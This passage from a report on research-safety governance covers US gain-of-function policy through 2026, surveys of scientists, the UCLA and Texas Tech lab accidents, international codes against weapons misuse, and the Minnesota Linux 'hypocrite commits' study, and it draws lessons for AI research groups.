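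The 2012 policy already allowed the government to classify research or stop funding it if a plan to reduce the risks was not enough, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, FAS (2012). The draft of the next policy came out in February 2013 and drew 38 comments. The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released* quotes Francis Collins, then the NIH director, as saying that the final version aimed to preserve the benefits of research "while minimizing the risk of misuse".

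The 2014 policy covered only 15 listed agents, so a researcher could easily tell whether it applied. It placed no duty on researchers working with any other agent, whatever the experiment. The 2017 rules instead described the pathogens they covered, which were those that researchers had enhanced and that were probably both highly virulent and capable of spreading uncontrollably among people. The rules did not cover viruses found in nature, even those that could cause a pandemic. Two members of a working group at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation pointed out that the health department took six years from the start of the H5N1 dispute to settle these rules.

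The COVID-19 pandemic, and concern about US-funded experiments on bat viruses in Wuhan, led the White House to rewrite its rules for risky pathogen research. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) described the new policy as broader than the old rules but narrower than a proposal from the previous year. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's approach as too weak, gave the policy an A minus in a New York Times article by Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it clearer and more specific than the earlier guidance, but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

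### The executive order of May 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement for the 2024 policy and suspended federally funded dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. A June notice from NIH, which the University of Maine passed on to its researchers, defined this research as work on an infectious agent or toxin that enhances its ability to cause disease or increases its transmissibility. NIH would end support for such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend it everywhere else. NIH also told all grant holders to review their ongoing research.

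Lipsitch cautiously supported the order. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, where he then worked, noted that several experts found the wording so vague that it could stop low-risk, high-benefit studies. By July 2025, NIH had suspended dozens of grants. The American Society for Microbiology protested in a letter on behalf of 40 organisations that some of the suspended research had long been considered essential to public health (ASM, 2025).

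### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The new U.S. Government policy carries the date 20 July 2026, and NIH announced it eight days later. It bars federal funding for research with a biological agent that has any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society:

1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms;
2. weakening useful immunity to the agent, or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
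3. making the agent resistant to useful treatments or harder to detect;
4. making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
5. changing which hosts or tissues the agent can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to the agent;
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

Most of these outcomes are old. Six of the Fink committee's seven categories appear again in some form, and the seventh, turning an agent into a weapon, overlaps with the outcome on dissemination. But the policy no longer lists pathogens. UCLA (2026) told its researchers that the policy, as issued, applies to all biological agents used in the life sciences.

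The ban covers research that aims at one of the seven outcomes, achieves it or has a "substantial risk" of achieving it. A separate category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could lead to one of them. Agencies may fund this work after a federal review establishes that the ban does not apply. "Potential" means that scientists with the relevant expertise would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy does not say when a non-trivial likelihood becomes a substantial risk, although that distinction can determine whether research is eligible for funding.

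### From attestation to audit

Before applying for funding, a virologist planning an experiment that might change which species a virus can infect would have to decide whether the work meets either definition and attest to her answer in writing. She would have to consider informational and technological risks as well as biological ones. If the work might meet a definition, she and her university's institutional review entity would complete an initial analysis of risks and benefits and submit it with the proposal.

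The review entity must have at least five members with enough life sciences expertise to judge such work, and none may have a conflict of interest. The policy encourages but does not require universities to include local residents and members of the biosafety committee. A separate university official certifies that every application is accurate.

If the funding agency is interested, the virologist and the review entity write a full assessment and a plan to mitigate the risks. The plan has to change the experiment so that it will not produce a dangerous result, and better locks and filters alone would not be enough. The agency sends both documents to a new independent review body, which should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or 30 in urgent cases. This body is independent of the applicant but has little independence from the government, because federal agencies set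 it up and officials sit on it alongside outside experts. It must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, which partly answers Lipsitch's complaint about the 2024 policy.

Once the project is running, the review entity checks at least once a year that the virologist is following the plan. If at any point it appears that the work may be dangerous gain-of-function research, she must stop it immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours.

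Most applicants will never deal with the federal reviewers because they will attest that their work is not dangerous. As a check, the review body may audit a random sample of up to 25% of these attestations each year, but the policy sets no minimum. A researcher who gives a deliberately false answer, or who fails to recognise and report an unexpected danger, can lose current funding and be ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years. The university can face the same penalties if one of its staff violates the policy. Grant agreements must also state that compliance is material to payment. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, a law firm summary, warns that this exposes recipients to claims under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government.

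A university that takes federal life-sciences money must check all its life-sciences research against the definitions, whoever pays for it, and report privately funded cases every year. An institution that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to do the same. The government acknowledges in a footnote that it would need new legislation to stop all such research.

The policy exempts purely computational work unless an entity of concern takes part. This is a little odd, because the harms that count against a laboratory experiment include an "information hazard". An experiment can therefore fall under the ban partly because of what others could learn from it, while a model that gives them the same knowledge is exempt.

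### Carrying it out

Agencies still have to issue guidance on what the policy leaves unclear for universities. The policy gives them 180 days to do this in one passage and 120 in another. NIH is working to the shorter deadline, which falls in mid-November, according to its notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The list of foreign entities of concern is due by the same deadline. The federal review body is due by 18 October, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review entities and start annual training.

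According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* web page in early September, all research the agency had flagged as potentially dangerous was still paused pending the agency's own requirements. Some of that work had been paused for more than a year.

While researchers waited, NIH (2026) published a draft biosafety policy on 19 August to replace the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. It would extend biosafety review to all biohazards, strengthen the local committees and cut procedures for low-risk work. The public can comment until 19 October. In September, RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urged agencies to adopt objective, published criteria for deciding what counts as dangerous.

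### For and against the ban

The main argument for a ban is that the research endangers people who never agreed to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* reports that, for some observers, the risk of an accident or deliberate misuse harming people all over the world outweighs any benefit. A committee at the university that hopes to win the grant may not give enough weight to the danger to outsiders.

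Supporters also think the new rules are easier to enforce. The U.S. Government says they replace several complex and subjective policies with a "single, clear standard". According to Nextgov, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the policy would hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable for reporting high-risk work. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, Wain-Hobson welcomes the broad category of potential research because no list could anticipate everything biologists will think of. He wishes the government had acted on the "excellent yet neglected" Fink report much earlier.

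ASM has a professional interest in the policy because many of its members do this research. In its statement, ASM (2026) called the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous and said the ban would "inhibit national preparedness" for infectious disease. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in facilities and training to make the work safe. Researchers use gain-of-function studies to anticipate how viruses may evolve and to design vaccines, so a ban could leave them less ready for a natural outbreak.

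The government responds that the policy leaves room for vaccines and other medical countermeasures. The text does state this, and reviewers are asked to weigh that benefit. But it is unclear how a scientist would use this assurance, because testing whether a virus can escape a new vaccine may come close to the second or third outcome on the list.

The complaint about vague wording is harder to attribute to self-interest, because Lipsitch shares it. He told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that officials might apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, went further and told Reardon she thinks the policy is meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research.

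It is too early to say who is right about preparedness, but the critics have the better case on the wording. A scientist can be wrong in good faith about whether a risk is substantial, and under this policy the mistake could cost her five years of funding. Guidance with worked examples would help. Until it appears, cautious researchers will probably avoid borderline work, including some that the government would have been willing to fund.

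### How life scientists behaved before the ban

A survey by Greene and colleagues in early 2022 shows how scientists behaved under the older, less strict system. Few junior researchers met their own standard for considering risks. The team wrote to 347 people at one US university and received 183 responses. They excluded 56 from people who had rushed or failed attention checks, leaving 127.

To keep the survey short, the researchers randomly assigned most respondents to questions about only one kind of risk: laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse or the release of dangerous information. A fourth, smaller group answered other questions. Respondents answered on a scale from never to daily. They met their own standard if they considered the risk at least as often as they thought a typical scientist in their field should.

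| Risk | Faculty who met their own standard | Postdocs, students and staff who met it | Respondents with training on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accidents | 3 of 6 | 4 of 19 | 70% |
| Deliberate misuse | 1 of 7 | 1 of 24 | 13% |
| Release of dangerous information | 4 of 6 | 4 of 22 | 7% |

Each group had only six or seven faculty, so one different answer would noticeably change the faculty results. Non-faculty most often answered that they had never or almost never considered misuse or information release in their own laboratory. Large majorities said these subjects never or almost never came up at lab meetings. Yet nearly everyone agreed that a typical researcher should consider all three risks at least once a year.

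At least 71% of respondents accepted some unofficial responsibility for each risk. But only seven thought career pressures encouraged scientists to think about any of the risks, and most thought the pressures discouraged it.

Some of this neglect may be reasonable. Almost all the respondents worked in laboratories with low or moderate containment; only four worked at the second-highest level and none at the highest. Asked how much harm their laboratory could do if they were careless, respondents gave 91 answers, of which 71 were "none" or "a small amount". A yeast geneticist who rarely thinks about bioterrorism is probably not endangering anyone. But people who have had no training on misuse and never discuss it are poorly placed to judge whether their work is harmless. Among the 17 people who answered a question on possible victims, most had thought about harm to the public, but far fewer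 had thought about harm to crops, livestock or wild animals.

Greene and colleagues note that asking how often people think about a risk may be a poor measure, because it makes more sense to consider misuse when planning a project or hiring someone than on a monthly schedule. They also expect that the scientists who ignored the invitation care less about these risks than those who replied. Actual concern could therefore be lower than the survey found, though a single survey of one university cannot show whether it is. The results agree with earlier, often smaller studies, in which many life scientists were unaware of dual-use problems or resisted the idea that their own work could have any.

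### The people who run the reviews

The staff who had to apply the policies were not very impressed by them either. For *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (2024), Gillum, Tran and colleagues surveyed biosafety and biosecurity professionals in March and April 2024, just before that year's policy came out, and analysed answers from 520 who worked in the United States. On a scale where 5 meant "extremely effective", respondents rated the 2014 policy 2.80 on average for reducing risk and the 2017 rules 2.65.

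Limited funding was one likely reason. Respondents at universities rated the financial support for the 2014 policy at 2.13 out of 5 and for the 2017 rules at 1.83. They gave 2.87 to the select agent programme, which controls access to particularly dangerous pathogens and toxins. Gillum and colleagues suggest that this programme may have scored higher because Congress made it law, whereas the other two were only conditions on funding. Biosecurity also received less staff time than biosafety. Of 295 people who said how they divided their work, 205 spent most or all of it on biosafety and 17 on biosecurity.

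Of 180 academic respondents, 93 said their workplace went beyond the policies by reviewing experiments outside the official list of agents and experiments. Institutions with five or more specialists were more likely to do this (56%) than those with one (20%). A university with one biosafety officer may care just as much about misuse, but the officer has little time left after the compulsory work.

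Respondents at universities also rated the 2014 policy's effect on research at 3.00, halfway between "extremely negative" and "extremely positive". This is some evidence against the fear that review severely hinders science, although the scientists themselves might have given a lower score, and the 2014 policy was much narrower than the 2026 one. All these figures reflect opinions, and many respondents skipped questions. Nobody has measured how many accidents or misuses the policies prevented.

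### What two decades of exhortation achieved

The Fink committee and its successors gave biologists a shared vocabulary, and most of the categories the committee proposed are now in the federal ban. Journals have procedures for handling worrying manuscripts. The flu researchers of 2012 showed that a field could pause its research for a while, though they did so during an international row about their work.

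The appeals seem to have had much less effect on ordinary habits. In 2022, after 18 years of reports and codes urging life scientists to think about misuse, most of the junior researchers surveyed at a top university said they almost never did. Life scientists may have thought about it even less in 2004, but no comparable survey from that year exists.

The gap between training on accidents and training on misuse suggests that requiring training reaches people whom encouragement alone does not. But most junior researchers still fell short of their own standard after compulsory training on accidents. The 2026 policy will require annual training on dangerous gain-of-function research, and universities should expect that training to have the same limits.

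The policy also gives researchers a strong financial reason to recognise danger in their own work, which exhortation never did. But they have reasons to keep quiet too, because admitting a doubt brings months of review, while a negative attestation may never be audited. NIH seems to know that penalties will not be enough, since its *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) still appeals to the "shared responsibility of every scientist" to weigh the risks and benefits of each experiment.

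Greene and colleagues favour a lighter approach, in which every project gets a brief check and only the few that raise concern get a fuller review. They point to the Dual-Use Quickscan, a quick public checklist for scientists from the Netherlands Biosecurity Office. Their survey suggests using it early. Respondents rated the burden of dealing with dangerous information at 2.39 out of 5 during study design, 2.64 during data collection and 3.29 during writing and publication. The advisory board reviewed the H5N1 papers at the publication stage. An AI group that first discusses misuse when its model weights are ready to upload will be in much the same position. It can still withhold the model, but by then a student may need the paper to graduate.

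## Chemistry: laboratory safety and codes against weapons use

University chemists have made the clearest attempt to change a research culture from the inside. The attempt followed a fatal fire at the University of California, Los Angeles in 2008 and an explosion at Texas Tech University in 2010. Laboratory safety should be easier to promote than preventing the misuse of pathogens, because the researchers who take the risks are usually the ones who get hurt. Even so, it is hard to show that academic chemists now work more safely. Chemists and biologists have also written international codes of conduct against using their science for weapons. The codes carry no penalties, and the evidence on whether codes change people's decisions is mixed.

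### The fire at UCLA

On 29 December 2008, Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant, was transferring a chemical that ignites in air when her plastic syringe came apart. She was not wearing a lab coat. The fire burned over 40% of her body, and she died 18 days later.

*A review and critique of academic lab safety research* (Ménard and Trant, 2020) describes failures at several levels of the university. Sangji's supervisor, the chemist Patrick Harran, said he had not trained her to handle such chemicals. A postdoc who may have given her some general advice had not followed the manufacturer's instructions himself and did not think he had ever read them. University policy did not require protective equipment. Safety officers knew that researchers used it inconsistently but had no power to penalise them. In the 14 months before Sangji's accident, students in other UCLA groups had suffered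 burns and cuts to the face in two similar accidents, and the university had failed to report either to the state regulator.

The regulator fined UCLA $31,875 in May 2009, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UCLA lab study stresses safety*. Prosecutors later brought felony charges against Harran and the university's governing board, the regents. They dropped the charges against the regents in July 2012, as the Los Angeles Times' *UC regents strike plea deal in UCLA chemistry lab death* (2012) reported. In return, the regents accepted responsibility for conditions in the laboratory, agreed to safety measures and endowed a $500,000 scholarship in Sangji's name.

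Harran faced four counts of wilfully violating state safety standards. In 2014 he made a deal to avoid prosecution if he met certain conditions for five years. He agreed to do 800 hours of community service in UCLA's hospitals, teach organic chemistry to inner-city students in the summers and, according to the Daily Bruin (2018), pay $10,000 to a burn centre. A judge dismissed the charges in September 2018. Chemistry World's *Criminal charges dismissed early against UCLA's Patrick Harran* notes that this was nine months early and that the district attorney's office objected. The prosecution was probably the first in the US over an accident in an academic laboratory, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018).

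### The explosion at Texas Tech

On 7 January 2010 a compound detonated in front of a fifth-year graduate student at Texas Tech. He lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye. His group made new explosive compounds for an explosives-detection programme funded by the Department of Homeland Security. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that cannot make or enforce rules, investigated the explosion.

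The two supervisors had set a limit of 100 milligrams per batch, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*. They told some students and assumed that senior students would tell the rest. None of the students the investigators interviewed knew of a strict limit. The injured student and a first-year student he was mentoring wanted a single batch large enough for all their tests, so they made about 10 grams, a hundred times the limit. They didn't ask a supervisor first, and no rule required them to. Wearing goggles was a personal choice in the laboratory, and the injured student had taken his off.

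The group had already had a warning about three years earlier, when another student mixed up units and made 30 grams of a known explosive. A supervisor found out at a group meeting and immediately divided the material into smaller amounts. The student who was later injured saw this happen. Nobody reported the near miss outside the research groups, and some students who joined later did not hear of it until after the explosion.

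Texas Tech had rules and committees, but they dealt with other dangers. The funding agreements required prior approval for research on human subjects, animals and recombinant DNA, but not for making explosives. The university had modelled its chemical safety plan on a federal standard that mainly concerns exposure to toxic substances. Even that plan was voluntary, because Texas had not extended workplace safety law to employees of public universities. An AI group can be in a similar position if its university has several committees but none is responsible for the group's main hazard.

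Inspectors often found safety violations in the chemistry laboratories and reported them to the supervisor and the head of department, but often nobody fixed them. The safety office could not close a laboratory, and it reported to the vice president for administration and finance, who had no authority over research. Some supervisors thought the inspectors were "building a case" against them, and said they could not "babysit" their students. The Chemical Safety Board compared the department to a set of "fiefdoms", in which professors did more or less as they liked. The head of department was supposed to oversee safety, but heads usually run their own research groups.

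After the explosion, every university in the programme voluntarily stopped its work with explosives until outside experts had audited the laboratories. Texas Tech stopped for about four months and others for up to ten. Texas Tech's supervisors set a new written limit of 50 milligrams, the biosafety committee started reviewing work with explosives, and the safety office moved under the vice president for research. Homeland Security began requiring a safety plan from the university centres it funded, including faculty supervision of students and independent expert review. The Chemical Safety Board called the department's failure to do this earlier a missed opportunity.

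The board had gathered preliminary information on 120 accidents in university laboratories since 2001, and thought many of the same problems existed elsewhere. It asked the American Chemical Society (ACS), the main US professional body for chemists, to write guidance on assessing hazards in research laboratories, because most existing methods came from industry. The ACS published the guidance in 2013, according to APLU, an association of public universities.

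### What *Safe Science* asked for

The National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014), written by a committee of chemists, safety specialists and university administrators, proposed a wider reform. It defines safety culture partly as the importance of safety "relative to other priorities". Under this definition, a university's safety culture depends partly on what happens when safety would delay a paper, and not just on whether the university claims to value safety. The committee found that universities often gave researchers too little incentive to work safely, and sometimes discouraged them from doing so.

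Students and postdocs have the most to lose from an accident, but they depend on their supervisors for money, references and a future career, so they may be afraid to complain. The committee therefore gave each group different duties:

- University leaders should count the promotion of safety in decisions on tenure, promotion and pay. They should also pay for protective equipment and waste disposal, so that supervisors do not have to take the money from their grants.
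- Heads of department should get researchers, supervisors and safety staff to work together, and should make use of reports of near misses when planning.
- Group leaders should follow the rules themselves, train people before they start work and set aside time at meetings for safety concerns. They should make it easier for junior members to disagree with them, and require students to report near misses.
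- Students and other researchers should raise concerns, serve on safety committees and help inspect other laboratories. Together with their supervisor, they should write an analysis of the hazards in the laboratory notebook before an experiment.

The committee also wanted ACS and the university associations to run a national, anonymous system for reporting accidents and near misses. It warned that people hide or distort such information if they expect punishment. Felony charges may make supervisors more careful, but they also give supervisors a reason to say little after an accident.

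Most of these duties would also apply to computing. Without a new committee, doctoral students can write down who might misuse a model before they train it, and supervisors can ask about misuse at weekly meetings.

### Whether practice changed

People close to the reforms were optimistic. *A research university's rapid response to a fatal chemistry accident* (Gibson, Schröder and Wayne, 2014), which is UCLA's own account, says the university "quickly and comprehensively transformed" its safety programme after the fire. Neal Langerman, a safety consultant and former chemistry professor, said in Scientific American's *In the wake of the Harran plea deal* that the prosecution had caught the attention of "virtually every research chemist out there".

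More than ten years after the fire, Ménard and Trant reviewed the research on safety in academic laboratories and found "no evidence of sweeping, fundamental changes". They cite a 2016 survey by Schröder and colleagues in which academic researchers reported worse safety habits than researchers elsewhere.

| Reported habit | Universities | Industry | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing risks | 18% | 43% | 36% |
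| Consistently wearing a lab coat | 66% | 87% | 73% |
| Consistently wearing eye protection | 61% | 83% | 76% |

Some of the gap may come from differences in the work, since chemists who work at computers don't need goggles. But those differences don't easily explain an 18% rate of risk assessment six years after the explosion at Texas Tech. In a small Canadian study, 88% of participants called safety a high priority in their laboratory, yet 27% said they never assessed risks before laboratory work. There was a similar gap between attitudes and practice among the life scientists who thought their field should consider misuse more often than they did themselves.

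These figures are all self-reported, and people tend to exaggerate their good habits, so actual practice may be worse. In several studies, between 25% and 38% of laboratory workers had been in an accident or suffered an injury that their supervisor never heard about.

Training has not clearly solved the problem either. Most studies of safety training had no control group and did not check how people behaved afterwards. One study found that specific training sessions for undergraduates improved their self-reported knowledge and attitudes, but not their behaviour.

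Institutions also did not adopt the more demanding incentives. Ménard and Trant knew of no supervisor who had lost a job or funding because of a poor safety record. In 2017, ACS began requiring experimental papers to include hazard warnings, but only "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to authors and reviewers. In early 2021, 29 chemistry departments prominently displayed a mission statement on their websites, and only two of the statements mentioned safe practice, according to the ACS Division of Chemical Health and Safety's *Resources for improving safety culture, training, and awareness in the academic laboratory* (2022). This is a little surprising, since mentioning safety in a mission statement takes little effort.

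The largest gap is that nobody had compiled a comprehensive record of accidents or near misses in academic laboratories by the time of the review, so nobody could tell whether they had become less common. This makes the review weaker evidence that laboratories failed to change. The Chemical Institute of Canada's *Taking a hard look at safety culture in academic laboratories* goes too far in claiming that Sangji's death resulted in "no practical change at all". UCLA and Texas Tech both changed their rules, and Texas Tech had its safety office report to somebody with authority over research. It is less clear whether departments without an accident made similar changes.

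Chemists could also find out about their accidents more easily than AI researchers can. When an explosion happens in a laboratory, colleagues know right away where it happened and who was hurt. If a stranger misuses a published model two years after its release, the group that trained it may never find out. AI groups should therefore expect to learn less from accidents than chemists did, and would need a system for reporting near misses even more.

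### The Hague and Tianjin guidelines

Laboratory safety rules mainly protect people in the building. Codes of conduct can also ask scientists to consider what others might do with their work. Two international sets of guidelines do this, one for chemistry and one for biology.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty banning these weapons, helped chemists write the Hague Ethical Guidelines in 2015. The idea came from Germany, and experts from 24 countries worked on the text. OPCW's *Hague Ethical Guidelines 2nd Workshop Report* describes a comparison of 142 existing codes relevant to chemistry. The core element of the nine in the guidelines is that achievements in chemistry should "benefit humankind and protect the environment" (OPCW, 2025). Another asks teachers, chemists and policymakers to be aware that people can use chemicals as weapons.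 Others cover subjects such as safety, security and sustainability.

OPCW's *The Hague Ethical Guidelines*, which the drafters did not intend to replace existing codes, asks organisations to build its elements into their own codes. Those codes need not mention chemical weapons. ACS soon used the guidelines in this way when it brought together 30 chemists from 18 countries in Kuala Lumpur to draft a Global Chemists' Code of Ethics, according to Chemistry World. The international chemistry union, IUPAC, also endorsed the guidelines and describes them as "discussion points" as well as material for codes.

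The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021 grew out of a model code that China and Pakistan had proposed to members of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans biological weapons. Tianjin University and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security adapted the code with the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of more than 140 academies of science, medicine and engineering. They held two online workshops with scientists and kept in close touch with the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*. Wang, Song and Zhang (2021), who work at Tianjin University, describe the guidelines as ten guiding principles and standards of conduct. The principles cover a whole project, from training and managing risks to publishing results, and give duties to institutions as well as individuals.

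Neither set of guidelines has a penalty for ignoring it. A chemist could go to prison under national law for making a weapon, but no law requires chemists to think about misuse. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* says only that scientists, institutions and governments are "encouraged" to adopt elements of the text. A university could put the principles into its employment rules or its conditions for starting a project, and then discipline people who ignored them.

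The lack of penalties probably made agreement easier. The Tianjin guidelines had support from institutions in both China and the United States, which is rare for anything to do with biological weapons, and governments would have fought much harder over a binding text. A teacher or a worried student can also cite the guidelines. But endorsements are a poor measure of success, because a scientist may never have read a code that their organisation has endorsed.

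### The drug-discovery exercise

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in North Carolina, uses machine learning to search for new medicines. *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons* (Hendrix, 2022) recounts how Switzerland's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats invited the company's researchers to a conference and asked them to consider the security risks of new technology. To prepare, the researchers tested what someone with bad intentions could get from one of their own models.

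In six hours, a company's AI model for drug discovery proposed tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be potent chemical weapons, according to Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*. The company's researchers and two European security specialists published a warning, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022), which admitted that the researchers had not considered such misuse before. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) calls the paper a "wake-up call" for others using AI to discover drugs.

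The model only predicted that the molecules would be toxic, and some of the predictions may be wrong. To turn the list into a weapon, somebody would still have to make a substance, test it and find a way to use it against people. An attacker who can already make a known poison also has little need for a new one. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, calls the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and points out that the world already has plenty of chemical warfare agents.

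The exercise is therefore weak evidence that AI has made chemical attacks much easier. It is better evidence about research culture, because people who worked with toxicity predictions had not asked who else might want them. The Hague guidelines had been public for more than six years when the paper came out, but the researchers considered misuse only after outsiders asked them a specific question and set a deadline for the answer.

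A university group could have done the same thing without any committee reviewing it. But NIH supported the research, and a question about misuse on a grant application might have had the same effect as the invitation, and earlier.

### An experiment on the ACM Code of Ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society for computer scientists, adopted its first code of ethics in 1972 and updated it in 2018. The ACM says the code should serve as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code affects the decisions people make in software development.

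Researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States and asked them to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told about half the participants that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version and let them open the full text. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios in random order, on subjects such as collecting user data, reporting problems and being honest with customers. For each scenario, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

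The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for either students or professionals. The team tracked whether students had opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the background page, and excluding the two students who had done neither did not change the result.

In some scenarios, the code could do little to improve students' choices. In one, students chose between copying work onto a personal drive to continue at home and staying late at the office. Of the 29 students who saw the code, 27 chose to stay late, as did 32 of the 34 who did not see it.

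The experiment could also have missed a modest effect. In another scenario about intellectual property, 35 of the 49 professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 28 of the 56 who did not see it. With so many comparisons, a gap of this size will sometimes appear by chance, but a larger study might have shown that some of these differences were real. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was limited. They also measured what people said they would do, and real decisions rarely come with only two options.

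Members of the comparison group had just read that their new employer cared about strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested whether a detailed code adds anything to a general reminder, not whether a code is better than no mention of ethics. A single reading also could not reproduce the effect of a code that a department teaches every year and enforces.

Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect. These results suggest that a code can sometimes help, but a university should not expect much from emailing one to its staff.

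McNamara and colleagues also tested whether knowing about a real scandal affects people's decisions. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen case, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only when it detected an emissions test. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to write the cheating software. Students who did not mention the scandal were significantly more likely to agree to write the software (p = 0.013). The students who remembered the scandal may have cared more about ethics in the first place, so this does not show that knowing about it changed their decisions. A university could test this by teaching the case to some classes, giving the code of ethics to others and comparing what the students decide.

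## Minnesota and Zurich: two computing studies that ethics review did not stop

Universities set up ethics committees so that someone other than the researcher reviews a study, but this made little difference in two computing studies. Researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the people who maintain Linux, and consulted their institutional review board (IRB) only after a conference had accepted their paper. The board decided that the study involved no human subjects. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum without telling its users. Their committee had raised the right concerns before the experiment began, but its advice was not binding.

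### Flawed patches for the Linux kernel

Linux is a free operating system that runs on much of the world's computing infrastructure. Anyone can propose a change to its core, the kernel, by emailing a "patch" to the developers who maintain it. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu at the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether a malicious contributor could hide a new weakness in a small, apparently helpful fix. They called such patches "hypocrite commits".

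In August 2020 the researchers tried it on the real maintainers. They used false identities, according to a timeline that the kernel developer Cook (2021) quotes in *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*. The programme committee of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, later traced five patches to two anonymous email addresses. Its statement, IEEE S&P (2021), says that three were buggy and that the maintainers rejected all three, though not necessarily because they had spotted the bugs. The fourth was valid and went into the kernel. The fifth was unrelated to the study, and the researchers had sent it from one of the false accounts by accident.

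No Linux user seems to have received flawed code because of the experiment. But the maintainers had spent time on patches from people who were deceiving them, and nobody had asked for the maintainers' consent.

### When the researchers consulted the board

According to Feitelson's *We do not appreciate being experimented on* (2021), Wu and Lu wrote in their paper that the university's IRB had "reviewed the procedures of the experiment and determined that this is not human research". The board had not done so before the experiment, though a reader would naturally assume it had.

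The conference reviewed the paper in autumn 2020. All four reviewers recommended accepting it, and their scores put it in the top 5% of submissions. One of them briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, but nobody followed it up. The committee did not discuss the paper at its online meeting because the reviewers already agreed.

In November the authors posted the abstract on Twitter, and several people objected. Four security specialists, including Linderud and Torres-Arias, then wrote to the conference chairs. In their letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, they said there was no sign of IRB approval and quoted one author's Twitter reply: "No, we did not. This is a regular bug-patching process". They also worried that researchers everywhere would lose the trust of open-source developers.

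The chairs asked the researchers to clarify the matter with their IRB. The researchers filled in a form, and the board determined that the study was not human-subjects research and so was outside its jurisdiction. By then at least three months had passed since they sent the patches. The chairs and reviewers discussed the paper again and kept it in the programme. They later admitted that inviting the researchers to consult the board so late had been a mistake, because researchers should get a determination before they run an experiment.

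### Why the board found no human subjects

The researchers had emailed the maintainers and recorded what they did with the patches, which seems to fit the Common Rule's definition of research on human subjects. But the researchers described the experiment differently in a set of answers about the paper: "We send the emails to the Linux community and seek community feedback." On that view, they were studying how a project reviews code, and the reviewers were incidental.

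Feitelson replies that a community consists of individuals, and that the researchers obtained information about how those individuals behaved. He also points out that Wu and Lu wanted to keep the maintainers anonymous, since approving faulty code could embarrass a maintainer. Anonymity would seem unnecessary if the study revealed nothing about people.

The board may not have known enough to notice this. When the programme committee reviewed the IRB documents in 2021, it found potential problems in how the researchers had described the experiments and concluded that they had given the board too little detail. The ruling is therefore poor evidence of what a fully informed board would have decided.

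The university did not blame the form, however. Michael Oakes, its incoming interim vice-president for research, had led IRBs for 20 years. He told Times Higher Education (*Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting*, 2021) that applying IRB processes to computer science experiments was misguided. He thought the researchers should have asked for permission, but he saw overseeing them as the department's job.

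There is some case for defining experiments on humans narrowly. In the comments under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader objected that even an ordinary patch would count as an experiment on humans if its author later mentioned it in a paper. The reader also noted that employers send staff fake phishing emails without asking each one first. Another replied that a senior manager approves such tests, and that employees have usually accepted them as a condition of using the company's systems. The kernel maintainers had no such arrangement with the University of Minnesota.

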